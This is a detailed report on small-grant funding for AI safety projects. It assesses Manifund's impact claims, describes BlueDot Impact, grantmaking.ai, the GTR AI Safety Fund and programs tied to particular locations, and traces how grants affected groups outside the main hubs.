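For simplicity, the calculation treats all donations within a year as one investment round and assumes that donors buy the same share of the project every year.

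The result also depends on other assumptions. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is only $108 million. The other $52 million depends on hiring and Resolution's computing needs. The 20% is a guess. Manifund considers it conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but Coefficient Giving describes its grant as support for a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, who did not come from Timaeus.

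Manifund's comparison with shares is also mistaken because it doesn't account for dilution. When a company sells new shares, the earlier investors own a smaller part of it. If donors bought 20% of Timaeus in 2023 and new donors bought 20% in each of the next three years, the first donors' stake would shrink to 0.8³, or about 51%, of its original size.

| Assumptions | Value per dollar | Value of the 2023 grant |
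|---|---|---|
| Manifund's calculation | $53 | $7.6M |
| Only the $108M base grant | $36 | $5.2M |
| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit | $27 | $3.8M |
| New donors buy 20% each year | $27 | $3.9M |
| Base grant and 10% of the credit | $18 | $2.6M |

Using only the base grant lowers the value to almost exactly the program's cost, and the other changes bring it well below that. The original investment would still have done very well by this measure, but the claim that it repaid the whole program depends on favorable assumptions.

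A more basic problem is that Manifund's calculation measures fundraising rather than impact. Investors pay more for a company's shares because they expect profits, while the size of Coefficient's grant reflects what Coefficient hopes to achieve when Resolution spends the money. The calculation would give the same answer even if Resolution spent all $160 million and discovered nothing useful.

It also gives early donors credit for later events that might have happened without them. SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 later in 2023, and Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received its other funding anyway. Timaeus founder Jesse Hoogland said the Manifund money let the team start months earlier, and he was "pretty sure" that the public support helped it win later grants. Both are real benefits, but neither is worth a fixed share of Resolution's grant.

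Choosing the best grant afterward is less of a problem for judging whether a program was worthwhile than for predicting what the next donation will do. If one grant had done more good than the whole program cost, the program would have been worthwhile even if every other grant had achieved nothing, provided none had done serious harm. Suppose one project in 400 becomes a success of this size. A program with 201 projects would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one, but another cycle of 88 projects would have only a 20% chance. If the true rate were one in 100, the next cycle's chance would be 59%. A donor can't tell from a single success which rate is closer to the truth.

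The $7,200 that Becker gave Rob Long in 2023 is a more persuasive example for small grants. It paid for five weeks of research on whether AI systems might be conscious, when Long would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. But Becker already considered Long one of the world's leading experts on the subject, so the case is weak evidence that the program can find unknown people.

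### What applicants give up by going public

For each grant, Manifund publishes the recipient's name, the project description, the amount and the regrantor's explanation. This can help a new project. For example, Neuronpedia, which builds tools for studying the inside of AI models, started with a $2,500 proposal that attracted regrantors' attention. It later received money from several other funders, and researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use its tools.

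Public support can also draw in donors who trust the first one. Rachel Weinberg and Kidd added money to Timaeus partly because Evan Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland, had funded it and explained why. Leech's survey received $9,000 from two regrantors. An Open Philanthropy employee then read about it in a forum post, and Open Philanthropy gave $5,000. Other donors added $12,000. Manifund has since written that the post led Coefficient (Open Philanthropy's new name) to fund "the rest", which overstates Coefficient's contribution.

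A public page has drawbacks that a private application doesn't. Someone planning to leave a job may not want their employer to read about it, and a group working under a hostile government may not be able to publish its members' names. Everyone can also read an applicant's honest answer about how the project could fail, and a regrantor's doubts. Richardson's public concerns about SaferAI's leadership were based partly on the organization's own proposal.

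Manifund recommends that people whose projects are unsuitable for publication apply to the LTFF, SFF or Open Philanthropy. That advice is out of date because the LTFF has closed. The Transformative AI Fund is the LTFF's closest replacement for small grants.

Other funders can also see when a proposal attracts no money. They may infer that regrantors rejected it, even if nobody read it. An applicant can reduce this risk by contacting a suitable regrantor before posting, or by setting a minimum low enough for one person to cover.

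Manifund counts about 144 funded projects in 2025, but its funder bulletin does not give the number of proposals that failed, so the share that get nothing is unknown. Large campaigns such as Apart Research's 2025 appeal are a poor guide to a typical proposal's chances because they already have supporters. Even in Apart's campaign, four regrantors gave $115,000 of the $135,000 raised, so donations from the general public may not make up for a lack of interest among regrantors.

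### The Falcon Fund

In April 2026 Manifund launched the Falcon Fund, which applies the same fast approach to animal welfare. The regrantor Marcus Abramovitch runs it without a salary. Projects on how advanced AI will affect animals are of particular interest, so the fund could suit someone who wants to test whether AI models take animal suffering into account, but it doesn't fund AI safety in general.

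Manifund's *Falcon Fund* usually makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000. Abramovitch aims to decide within a week, and Manifund promises to send the money within three days of the decision. He originally planned to rely more on finding recipients himself than on applications, but the fund now has an open call for proposals with no deadline.

Abramovitch gave $20,000 for text intended to teach AI models to reason well about animals. Explaining his quick decision, he said he liked several of the people involved and knew of no other grantmaker who would pay for the work. But he thought a project of this size was unlikely to change AI models much, and that developers might undo its effects later in training. He gave less than he thought the team could use because he didn't know how much the fund would raise.

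The fund has had trouble raising money too. Manifund wanted $2 million by mid-May, and Chen later reopened the appeal with a lower minimum. By September 29 Abramovitch had given away $140,000 in five grants, and he renewed the call for proposals with $500,000 available. On November 1 the fund's page showed 17 proposals and completed donations to three projects. Those numbers don't give a rejection rate, since proposals were still arriving the day before.

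### Donors who make their own grants

Manifund now also lets people with at least $50,000 to donate in 2026 become self-funded regrantors. They choose the projects, and Manifund handles fiscal sponsorship, contracts and payments. This helps people who give through a donor-advised fund, an account for charitable donations that normally pays only established charities. Without a sponsor, they can't easily support a student or an unregistered group.

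Leo Gao tested the idea with very small grants. According to Manifund's *Find funding fast*, he had made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical AI safety, and wanted unusual, ambitious ideas that others might hesitate to fund.

Self-funded regrantors don't need a budget from Manifund, so they may bring interests and contacts that its staff would not have chosen. Manifund says it especially wants donors whose networks the program doesn't cover well. For example, a software engineer from Kenya with a high salary at an AI company could fund researchers she knows in Nairobi without setting up a foundation. But wealth is no evidence of good judgment, and her grants would help people in Nairobi only if she chose to look for projects there.

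### Money for the 2026 program

By July 2026, regrantors had spent $2.0 million of the 2025 cycle's $2.1 million budget. That left little for new proposals unless regrantors' budgets had been topped up or another donor agreed to contribute.

Manifund asked donors for at least $2 million for 2026, which would give 10 to 15 regrantors budgets of $100,000 each, with extra money for those who chose well. With $5 million, it would give budgets of $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others. It asks donors to add 5% for its own costs.

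The larger plan would probably do more for unknown applicants, because it would add 20 people with their own contacts and interests. A budget of $50,000 covers about eight median-sized grants. That is enough for a new regrantor to fund several people they don't know, but not enough to pay one person's salary for a year and still support others. As of November 1, Manifund's funder bulletin did not report how much the appeal had raised. Many of the 34 people on its list had agreed to serve, but their budgets depended on how much came in.

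## Fast open grants at BlueDot Impact, grantmaking.ai and the GTR AI Safety Fund

BlueDot Impact made more grants in the first ten months of 2026 than the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made in nine years. BlueDot has run AI safety courses since 2022, and its grants began as a minor extra for participants. By November 1, 2026, Manifund had counted 1,276 BlueDot grants worth $9.15 million. Only 27 of these, totaling $12,012, were from before 2026.

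Two other programs opened to all kinds of applicants the same year. The database grantmaking.ai held a single $1 million round in July, and the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin began taking applications in September.

### How BlueDot opened its grants to outsiders

In 2024, only people taking or facilitating a BlueDot course could apply for a rapid grant. According to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*, staff tried to answer within two working days and reimbursed costs afterward, so participants presumably had to pay first.

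BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes 77 grants, averaging about $650, that went mostly to its course participants and facilitators. A typical grant paid a few hundred dollars for computing to test an AI model or repeat published safety research. Staff found that some of their best grants had paid for other things, sometimes after they had approached people and suggested they apply. They raised the maximum to $10,000 and began to advertise grants for events and community building.

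The maximum grant is now $20,000. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* states that applicants to any of its programs do not need to have taken a course, but its *Rapid Grants* adds that people are more likely to get a grant if they have taken or facilitated one, or are active in the AI safety or biosecurity community. BlueDot does not give success rates for applicants with and without these ties, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

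Former BlueDot participants have an advantage because staff can look up their coursework in minutes. This advantage is also easier to gain from a distance than most connections in the field. BlueDot teaches online, so a student in Lagos can join a course without moving, whereas getting a mentor's recommendation from a program in Berkeley usually requires spending months there.

### BlueDot's four programs

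The table shows BlueDot's totals in late November 2026, which include biosecurity as well as AI safety.

| Program | Purpose | Size | Usual decision time | Grants | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Grants | Projects, events, travel, time to explore | up to $20,000 | 5 days | 1,359 | $4.3M | $3,200 |
| Career Transition Grants | Moving into the field full-time | $20,000–200,000 | 2 weeks | 84 | $5.3M | $63,000 |
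| Media Grants | Journalists, writers and other creators | $20,000–200,000 | 4 weeks | 11 | $0.8M | $73,000 |
| Seed Grants | New projects and organizations | $20,000–200,000 | 4 weeks | 19 | $1.5M | $79,000 |

Rapid Grants are getting larger. BlueDot added 178 in the first three weeks of November, worth about $0.8 million in total, or roughly $4,500 each. The mean up to then was about $3,000.

A Rapid Grant application takes about 15 minutes and covers the plan and the budget. BlueDot makes a decision in five days on average. Successful applicants then submit a claim, and BlueDot pays the whole sum in a single payment after any required checks. Recipients send a short report within 60 days of finishing.

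Career Transition Grants come with more obligations. Recipients must work on the transition full-time, send weekly updates, and return any unspent money if they find a full-time job. A lecturer in Manila who wants to spend two days a week on AI safety research is therefore ineligible, but could ask for a Rapid Grant, which can cover living costs. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* also generally rules out master's degrees and doctorates.

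Rapid Grants can also suit people who live where costs are low. Someone who needs $15,000 for six months of full-time work can use the 15-minute form. Someone in San Francisco would probably need more than $20,000 for the same work, and would have to complete the longer career application and perhaps an interview.

Seed Grants pay for the first 6 to 12 months of a new project, and BlueDot offers to introduce recipients to larger funders, including Coefficient Giving and Longview. These introductions are valuable to groups far from the hubs, which have few other ways to reach those funders.

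BlueDot became more important when it took over Coefficient's career program in September 2026, but applicants it rejects can no longer try Coefficient's program instead. BlueDot also depends on Coefficient for much of its money, including a three-year, $25.6 million grant made in 2025, although BlueDot's chief executive says it has raised $71 million in total.

### Where BlueDot can and cannot pay

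BlueDot says it has funded events in "multiple countries", but it gives its totals by program, not by country. It lists 23 countries to which it cannot send money. Ten are in Africa, including Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa are not on the list.

The list also includes India and China, which together have more than a third of the world's people. The restriction is especially serious for India because Lightcone Commons also describes payments there as close to impossible. A student group in Bangalore therefore can't get money directly from two of the most accessible programs. BlueDot invites people to ask before applying if they are unsure whether a restriction affects them.

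### The grantmaking.ai round

grantmaking.ai's round is a useful test of open applications because the organizers published how many people applied and how many succeeded. Anton Makiievskyi provided $1 million for the round, and Manifund paid the grants. Brooks (2026) announced the round on June 29 in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, promising grants of $5,000 to $50,000. The organizers gave priority to applications submitted by July 13 and aimed to finish by July 28.

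Applicants did not need a legal entity. Most of each application was public, though applicants could keep some sensitive details private. The organizers would also consider career changes and exploratory work, but only on the basis of what the applicant had already done, which made the round less open to complete beginners than its form suggested.

Manifund reports these results:

| Stage | Applications | Share of all applications |
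|---|---|---|
| Received | 581 | 100% |
| Left after screening removed 143 | 438 | 75% |
| Endorsed by reviewers | 91 | 16% |
| Funded | 33 | 5.7% |

The mean grant was $30,303. Grants were capped at $50,000, so a few huge ones cannot have distorted this mean as they do at larger funders.

Fewer than 6% of applicants succeeded, compared with 19% at the LTFF in 2023–24. The success rate was similar in another public round with a large audience. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 awards from 654 applications, or 6.4%, for the blog's grants to projects in many fields. An easy form and wide publicity attract more applicants without increasing the money available.

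The $1 million averages $1,721 across all 581 applications, so it was reasonable for a typical applicant to spend an afternoon on the form, but probably not a week.

Lack of money seems to have stopped many projects that the reviewers liked. If all 33 funded projects were among the 91 endorsed ones, 58 endorsed projects got nothing. Funding those at the same average grant size would have cost another $1.76 million. Before the results, "Mckiev", who was answering applicants' questions under the launch post, had suggested that the field had plenty of money and too few great applicants. The 58 may not all have been great, but there doesn't seem to have been a shortage of projects worth considering.

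### Who judged the applications

The three reviewers were all Manifund regrantors: Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the research company Arb Research; Ryan Kidd of MATS; and the professional trader Marcus Abramovitch. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* (2026) describes their backgrounds and Leech's interests (critiques, tests of AI systems, and "weird maybe-cool ideas") but not how the organizers chose them. Austin Chen of Manifund also advised the project. The organizers most likely asked people they knew.

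Sharing judges with Manifund gave applicants fewer independent opinions, as at Lightcone Commons: someone whom Kidd had already turned down would meet him again.

To bring in other judges, the organizers set aside $100,000 of the budget for the people who left the best comments on applications, who could then choose which projects to fund. In principle, a local organizer in Nairobi could have earned a budget by explaining which African proposals were good. But commenters had about a month, and they had to hear about the round first.

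Public comments may also lead reviewers to follow the crowd. Ethan Cole, a reader of the launch post, warned that reviewers might be swayed by the first comments or by recognizable names, and proposed collecting their first opinions privately. Brooks agreed. The team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round. That decision was riskiest for unknown applicants, because well-known ones were more likely to have friends ready to comment.

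In a retrospective on August 14, the organizers wrote that they had "many ideas for the future" but needed time to settle their plans. Manifund summarizes the retrospective in one line and mentions no mistakes. As of November 1, the organizers had not announced a second round. As with Lightspeed Grants in 2023, a group that received money in July can't count on applying to the same program again.

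### A funder in Berlin

Unlike most open funders, the GTR AI Safety Fund is based outside the Bay Area and London. It belongs to the Global Technology Risk Foundation, a Berlin nonprofit founded in 2023 by the technology investor Jan Beckers and his sister Lisa Beckers. GTR Foundation's *German Tech Investor Jan Beckers Commits €50 Million to Reduce Risks* (2026) reports that Jan Beckers promised to spend the €50 million over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year.

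Anyone can apply at any time with a proposal of one to three pages and a CV. GTR aims to respond within 21 days with either a decision or an invitation to a call. It considers people at any career stage and has no geographic focus. It funds work on subjects including loss of control over AI, international agreements and the concentration of power. The foundation supports only nonprofit work, though Beckers's family office can invest in companies.

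GTR has not published a minimum or maximum grant size. It describes support ranging from initial money for research or computing to several years of help building an organization, so a request for €10,000 seems acceptable. But GTR emphasizes "exceptional talent" and entrepreneurial ambition in its publicity, so BlueDot may be a better match for an organizer who wants to run a modest reading group.

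The foundation is based outside the hubs but has funded groups both inside and outside them. It supported Safe AI Germany and the KIRA Center, a German policy organization, at an early stage, and it also supported Apollo Research in London. A funder's location affects whom its staff meet, so GTR's staff probably know more people in Berlin and Munich than in Nairobi or Jakarta. GTR also accepts nominations by email, which help people who already know someone willing to nominate them.

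The fund was seven weeks old on November 1, so there was little evidence yet of whether it could meet its 21-day target. GTR lists only four people, including both siblings. If the fund received as many applications as grantmaking.ai did, they would have trouble answering them all in three weeks unless they rejected some very quickly.

### Programs that set conditions of place

Some funders openly restrict grants by location. Mercor, which runs a platform for hiring experts, announced a $5 million AI safety fund in September 2026. It pays for researchers' time, computing, conference costs and help from the platform's experts. Applicants must be in the United States or the UK, so a researcher in Glasgow or Ohio can qualify. They also need a suitable employer because Mercor pays the researcher's institution, which rules out independent researchers.

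The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on new technologies, has a softer rule. It strongly prefers people who will work in person at its "nodes", shared workspaces in San Francisco and Berlin. Its 2026 program funds AI work connected with these nodes, typically with grants of $30,000 to $100,000. According to a copy of the program's terms on the grant directory Granted AI, Foresight considers applications for funding alone only in exceptional cases.

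This narrowed a program that had invited individuals and organizations worldwide, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant*, a listing for Foresight Institute's earlier grants. Under the newer rule, a group in Warsaw would have to move someone to Berlin or make a case for an exception. Foresight's *Secure AI Grant* lists typical grants of $10,000 to more than $300,000 and an annual budget of up to $5.5 million.

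Foresight made the change partly because people who share a workspace can exchange ideas and equipment, and staff can see how a project is going without asking for reports. It treats Berlin the same as San Francisco and has added a community node in Cape Town, so it isn't simply favoring the usual hubs. Still, a grant that requires someone to move from a distant city supports that person more than it supports work in the city they leave.

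BlueDot's Incubator Week has a similar effect. It brings founders to San Francisco for five days at BlueDot's expense and offers up to $200,000 to those whose plans it backs. Applications for the group starting on November 16, 2026, closed on November 11, so an applicant who still needed an American visa by then would have had almost no chance of getting one in time. Fulcrum, BlueDot's newer program with the company builder Entrepreneurs First, avoids this problem at its first stage, which is a seven-day remote challenge.

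A published location rule at least saves ineligible people from filling out the application. It is less clear how much location matters at programs without one, where reviewers may find nearby applicants easier to check.

### What a five-day decision can check

Within five days, BlueDot's staff can look at a stranger's linked paper or piece of software, confirm that a conference exists, compare a room's price with the budget, and ask the applicant a question. Five days is often too short for a busy referee to reply, an outside expert to study a draft, or the applicant to complete a trial project. Even with more time, reviewers may not be able to tell whether a first-time organizer will keep going when attendance falls.

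The number of decisions also limits how much BlueDot can check each application. The 178 Rapid Grants it added in early November amount to about 12 per working day. BlueDot has two staff members with the title "Talent Investor". If both worked only on Rapid Grants for eight hours a day, they would together have about 80 minutes per approved grant, which would also have to cover the time spent on rejected applications. BlueDot has not said how it divides this work, and other staff may help.

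The grantmaking.ai reviewers probably had less time. If each reviewer could spare 40 hours and they divided the 438 screened applications equally, they would have had 16 minutes per application.

BlueDot's career program has a longer review process. For promising applications, staff may examine work samples, consult an expert, contact a referee and interview the applicant, but they request more information only when it could change the decision. Foresight's earlier program sent strong proposals to technical advisers and aimed to decide within eight weeks.

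The size of the grant mostly determines whether the extra work is worthwhile. Suppose a quick check costs almost nothing and 60% of the projects it approves succeed, while a deeper check costs $1,700 for each funded project and 80% of the projects it approves succeed. The $1,700 covers the 17 hours that the earlier illustration allowed for a $20,000 grant before the legal check.

| | Cost per success, quick check | Cost per success, deeper check |
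|---|---|---|
| $3,000 grants | $5,000 | $5,900 |
| $60,000 grants | $100,000 | $77,100 |

With these assumed success rates, the deeper check becomes worthwhile at about $5,100. The exact figure matters less than the general pattern, which is that quick checks make sense for a typical Rapid Grant but are hard to defend for a typical career grant. BlueDot largely follows this pattern. When its maximum grant was $10,000, staff said they might call applicants who wanted more than $5,000.

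The calculation assumes that a failed project wastes only the grant. That is reasonable for a study group or a plane ticket, but not for some biological research, which could help someone cause harm. BlueDot also funds biosecurity, where even a $2,000 project from a stranger may deserve a specialist's opinion and more than five days of review.

The calculation also leaves out good projects that a quick review rejects. The Centre for Effective Altruism used short application forms in an earlier grant program, and *Effective Altruism Grants project update* acknowledges that the forms disadvantaged projects that were hard to describe briefly. Its staff tried to compensate by asking for more information about unclear cases. Astral Codex Ten turned down some good ideas because its evaluators could not study them closely enough to feel comfortable funding them.

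A fast rejection still has some value, because the applicant can try another funder the same week. Applicants the funder doesn't know can also start with a request that is easy to verify remotely, such as a venue's quoted price for three workshops or the computing needed to extend public software.

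## What small grants did for projects outside the hubs

A small grant is a lifeline if, without it, the project would have run out of money and stopped before anyone else funded it. Few projects publish enough about their finances to show whether this was the case. Public records also overrepresent projects that got money, because organizers who give up after being rejected rarely write about it.

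The table covers ten projects outside the hubs. The last column gives the date of the latest evidence of each project's work, so a project with an early date may still be running.

| Project | Based in | What kept it going | Active at least until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apart Research | Remote | Small grants and other donations, with about half the staff | June 2026 |
| Lyptus Research | Sydney | Probably small grants | April 2026 |
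| AI Safety Camp | Online | Unclear | January 2026 |
| ENAIS | Several European countries | Volunteers and unclear funding | January 2026 |
| AI Safety Berlin | Germany | Volunteers | February 2025 |
| EffiSciences | France | Unclear | October 2025 |
| Safe AI Germany | Germany | Several funders | March 2026 |
| Epistea and its research group | Prague | Larger grants | 2025 |
| ILINA Program | Kenya | Larger grants | Probably late 2026 |
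| Training project | South Africa | Unclear | – |

### Apart Research's 2025 appeal

Apart Research, which works remotely, runs weekend research competitions around the world and helps the best participants turn their results into papers. By spring 2025 it had held 42 competitions with more than 3,500 participants. Its earlier funders included the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the Foresight Institute and Astral Codex Ten.

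In its appeal on Manifund, Apart Research warned that its funding would run out in June 2025. It asked for $954,800 to pay eight full-time staff and run its programs for a year. That was 40% more than the roughly $680,000 it had raised in the previous 12 months.

One of Apart Research's donors publicly asked why an established group had no reserve, and a representative of Apart answered in the discussion *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*. Apart had been confident that the LTFF would renew its support, because Apart had done better than promised with its last grant. According to the representative, the manager in charge ranked the application second among all those they handled, but the fund was too short of money for a grant of that size. Other funders replied late, which left little time to look elsewhere. Open Philanthropy had not withdrawn any support, but it had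 given less than Apart hoped for.

The representative also admitted that Apart had hired staff expecting its income to keep growing as it had from 2022 to 2024, and had paid too little attention to its funders' finances. Some application forms allowed only 200 words, and Apart often learned what worried a funder after the decision, when its answers could no longer help. The representative thought that more time in San Francisco and London would have let the team give those answers sooner. This is Apart's account, and the funders may have had doubts that they never shared.

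Some kinds of work were also easier to fund than others. Apart found it fairly easy to get money for specific research projects, but its training for people around the world depended mainly on three funders: Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). When one of them dropped out, Apart had few others to ask.

Apart's appeal on Manifund had at one point raised only $346 of the $10,000 it needed before any money would be paid out. Then the regrantor Richard Ngo gave $100,000 in June, the month the funding was due to end, and the total on Manifund reached $135,000. That would cover less than two months of the budget Apart had asked for.

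By November 2025 Apart Research was down to about four full-time staff. It still ran its research fellowship and reported five more competitions since June, the latest with over 1,000 participants. In mid-2026 the event listing Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker included an Apart competition, sponsored by Schmidt Sciences, for participants from Latin America, Africa and Asia.

Ngo's grant was close to a lifeline for Apart. Without it, the Manifund appeal would have raised $35,000, about two weeks of the planned budget. But the $135,000 wasn't enough to keep Apart going by itself. The appeal budgeted $86,400 per staff member per year, so four people would have cost $28,800 a month and used up the whole sum in less than five months. Other donors must have paid for much of Apart's work after that.

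Apart had told donors that $120,000 would preserve its position in the field but would still mean cutting staff and all its programs. It did lose staff, but the main programs continued, so either the forecast was too pessimistic or the other donations were larger than Apart expected.

AI Safety Camp, a part-time online program that helps newcomers try out AI safety research, is another reason to be cautious about such warnings. Its organizers once published the appeal *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, but in January 2026 they were raising money for the twelfth edition. The warning may have been mistaken, or it may have brought in donors who kept the program running.

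The camp's funding position was still weak. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt Ellen asked for $90,000 on Manifund and needed at least $20,000. With 41 days left, nobody had pledged anything there. According to AI Safety Camp, SFF had promised to match up to $50,000 in further donations until March 31, but each donor had to email a receipt and agree that SFF could contact them.

### A group in Sydney that depended on one regrantor

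Lyptus Research is probably the clearest example of small grants keeping a project going. According to Manifund's dashboard, Joel Becker funded its founder, Sean, for a three-month career change in September 2025 and for research on cyberattacks in January 2026, then gave the new group $150,000 in April.

The first grant was meant to last until about December, so Sean went at most a few weeks without money before the second. Becker could act this quickly because he had followed the work and wasn't assessing a stranger. With a fund that took three months to decide, Sean would have had to apply for the second grant almost as soon as the first arrived.

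All $150,000 that Lyptus had raised on Manifund came from Becker. The group might have continued without him, since its founders may have had savings or other offers. He had used up his budget by then, so the next grant would have to come from someone who knew the group less well.

### Groups that volunteers can keep alive

ENAIS, the European Network for AI Safety, began in spring 2023 to connect researchers and organizers across European countries. All its coordinators were volunteers. ENAIS planned to create paid positions once it had funding, but told interested people that this might take several months and that they should not quit their jobs yet.

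Later that year Lightspeed Grants recommended $55,000 for it. ENAIS eventually had two co-directors and other staff. In *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels*, an appeal for people and money to start a group in the city, Gergő Gáspár argued that a paid organizer could introduce hundreds of professionals a year to AI safety. The senior people already working on AI safety in Brussels were too busy to run courses.

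Gáspár left ENAIS in 2025 to lead Effective Altruism UK. *ENAIS is looking for an Executive Director* (Gáspár and ENAIS, 2025) advertised for a part-time replacement to work 20 to 25 hours a week at €25 to €40 an hour. The six-month contract could be extended if the director did well and ENAIS had the money. Over 26 weeks, the pay comes to between €13,000 and €26,000, which is modest for a network that had reached thousands of people through its courses and helped start groups in Dublin and the Netherlands.

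The courses also relied on unpaid work. In a comment under its invitation to local organizers, *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (2025), ENAIS said on January 1, 2026, that it could not pay course facilitators in that round because of funding constraints. By April, ENAIS had announced no later course on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it usually announced its courses.

ENAIS's leadership therefore shrank from two co-directors to one part-time post, but the organization did not close. It would probably have existed without the Lightspeed grant, since volunteers had already started it. It is harder to judge how much more it achieved with the money, because ENAIS did not explain in its announcements how it spent the $55,000 or who funded it next.

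AI Safety Berlin was running without funding in February 2025, according to the newsletter *AIS Berlin, events, opportunities and the flipped gameboard*. Its organizers worked on it in their own time and were open to money but not actively looking for it.

For groups like these, a grant mostly pays for organizers' time. When the money ends, a group can keep its name, website and mailing list while its organizers run fewer courses and answer fewer emails, so counting only the groups that closed would understate the harm from funding gaps. Crediting a grant with saving a group that volunteers would have kept going anyway would be just as misleading.

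Lightspeed recommended $10,000 for the French organization EffiSciences in 2023. EffiSciences still had a board member on ENAIS's board in October 2025, so it outlasted the grant, but that doesn't show whether the grant made any difference.

Safe AI Germany's recent history is better documented. It had early support from the Berlin-based Global Technology Risk Foundation, and Austin Chen of Manifund gave it $5,000 in March 2026. Manifund's *2026 European Frontier AI Safety Day* describes a conference for about 230 people that would present projects from Safe AI Germany's incubator. The organizer already had support from BlueDot Impact and the Global Technology Risk Foundation and was asking donors on Manifund for the remaining funding.

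A project with several funders is less likely to end because one of them rejects it. A European group would have found it much harder to find several funders in 2023, when BlueDot was not yet making grants on any scale. Having more funders also means writing more applications and reports, which can be out of proportion to a grant of $5,000.

### Where larger grants did most of the work

The AI safety community in Prague grew partly through events. Longterm Wiki's *Organize the third Human-Aligned AI Summer School* records an LTFF grant of $110,000 for a four-day school there in summer 2022. The school was planned for 150 participants, so the grant came to about $733 per person. The money went to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, which is listed as receiving 14 other grants, including $5,000 to give books to promising students.

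Epistea supported the summer school and the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), and in 2022 it ran a season of events and residencies in Prague. In 2023 Lightspeed recommended a total of $460,500 for Epistea and ACS, more than eight times as much as for ENAIS. This was enough to employ a team, so Prague is a poor example of what small grants can do alone.

The summer school may have helped ACS by bringing researchers to Prague, but nobody has measured this. Epistea was probably more important because it was a local organization that could receive ACS's money and handle its administration, whereas many new groups have to find a sponsor abroad. Epistea was still providing this service in 2025, when it received SFF's grant for another project, Amplifying AI Safety.

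The ILINA Program also relied on larger sums. SFF recommended $369,000 for it in 2025, and the $210,000 Speculation Grant that preceded this was already above the usual limit for a small grant. Earlier, smaller donations may have helped ILINA reach that stage, but by 2025 a large funder could support it.

ILINA was probably still active in late 2026. An undated Manifund list of proposals includes one for a residency in January 2027 and one from Cecil Abungu for a junior fellowship for recent African graduates, which would combine ILINA's spring seminar with supervised research. A group that already has a large funder can use a small grant to pay for a new program like this one, without risking the whole organization if the donors say no.

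### Projects that raised little or nothing

Some public appeals raise little money. Carmen Csilla Medina proposed a training project to help more people in South Africa enter AI safety, and her proposal's title mentioned matched donations. Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund* page, which groups projects under that fund's name, shows $656 raised for the project.

At the lowest rate ENAIS offered its next director, $656 would pay for about three days of work. It could cover a few room bookings but could not have sustained a training program. Manifund lists the project as complete, but that doesn't show whether any training took place. If it did, other donors or volunteers must have provided most of what it needed.

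Two other projects on the same Manifund page had raised nothing there, though either organizer may have found support elsewhere. David Solar wanted a shared workspace for students at a university in Chile. Lucie Philippon wanted to hire people to work on policy before the AI summit that France hosted in February 2025, so money that arrived after the summit would have been too late.

An office for AI safety researchers in Belgrade did better, with about $10,500. It offered cheap or free desks to people who might have trouble getting EU visas, especially researchers from China and Russia. The organizer, Dušan Nešić, also worked at PIBBSS, a research program that Epistea supported, so the office probably did not have to pay him a full salary. A grant that size would support a full-time organizer for a few months at most, but it can keep an office open for much longer.

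The survival of Lyptus and Apart is not enough to conclude that a well-timed small grant usually saves a project, because many requests never get that far. Nobody knows how many of the organizers behind those requests would have built something equally good.

### Why a six-month grant leads straight to the next application

Most of the smaller groups have the same weakness. A six-month grant gives a team very little time to produce results before it has to ask for more money.

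A hypothetical group has two organizers who each earn $3,000 a month. The group spends another $1,000 a month on a room and other costs, so $42,000 lasts six months. The organizers need a month to prepare their first course, which runs for eight weeks. The next funder takes three months to decide and another month to pay.

| Time | Event | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Start of month 1 | The grant arrives | $42,000 |
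| Start of month 2 | The first course begins | $35,000 |
| End of month 2 | Last chance to apply without a gap | $28,000 |
| End of month 3 | The first course ends | $21,000 |
| End of month 5 | The funder decides | $7,000 |
| End of month 6 | New money arrives or the group has none | $0 |

The organizers have to apply when their first course is half finished. They can report how many people enrolled, but not how many completed it or what the participants did next. If the funder rejects them, they have one month of money left. If they apply to a second funder that takes just as long, they go three months without pay and need $21,000 to cover the gap.

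Groups can avoid some of this risk by applying to several funders at once. If each application takes one organizer a week, three applications take three of the group's 52 working weeks, or about 6%, which is tolerable. The uncertainty probably does more harm, because an organizer with one month's pay left has good reason to look for another job, and the group can't promise anyone a second course.

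The timeline also depends on the funder answering on time. In 2023, an LTFF applicant commented on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* that they had applied at the end of April and emailed twice over four months without a reply. The fund apologized for the delay and for missing the emails. In the example, an answer after four months would arrive on the day the money ran out, and payment would take another month.

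After a rejection, applicants may also have to apply to another fund and wait again. In *Funding and job opportunities, events and thoughts* (2025), Gáspár reminded organizers that projects turned down by the LTFF could still try the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports community building. But they had to apply separately, even if they had allowed the LTFF to forward their original application.

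The ENAIS job had the same problem. A director who started in December 2025 would have finished the contract around the end of May. If a funder needed four months to decide and pay, the director would have had to apply by the end of January to secure the next contract, after about two months of part-time work.

Having to renew grants often also reduces a project's chance of lasting. Suppose a good group has an 80% chance of getting each renewal. To run for two years on six-month grants, it needs three renewals, and its chance of getting all three is 0.8³, or about 51%. With one-year grants, it needs only one renewal, so its chance is 80%. The real difference may be smaller, because a group that loses one funder can sometimes find another.

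Short grants are useful as trials. With $420,000, a funder can try out ten such groups for six months or five for a year. If it knows little about any of them, it learns more from ten, and it can stop paying for the weak ones sooner. Becker used his first grant to Sean as a trial.

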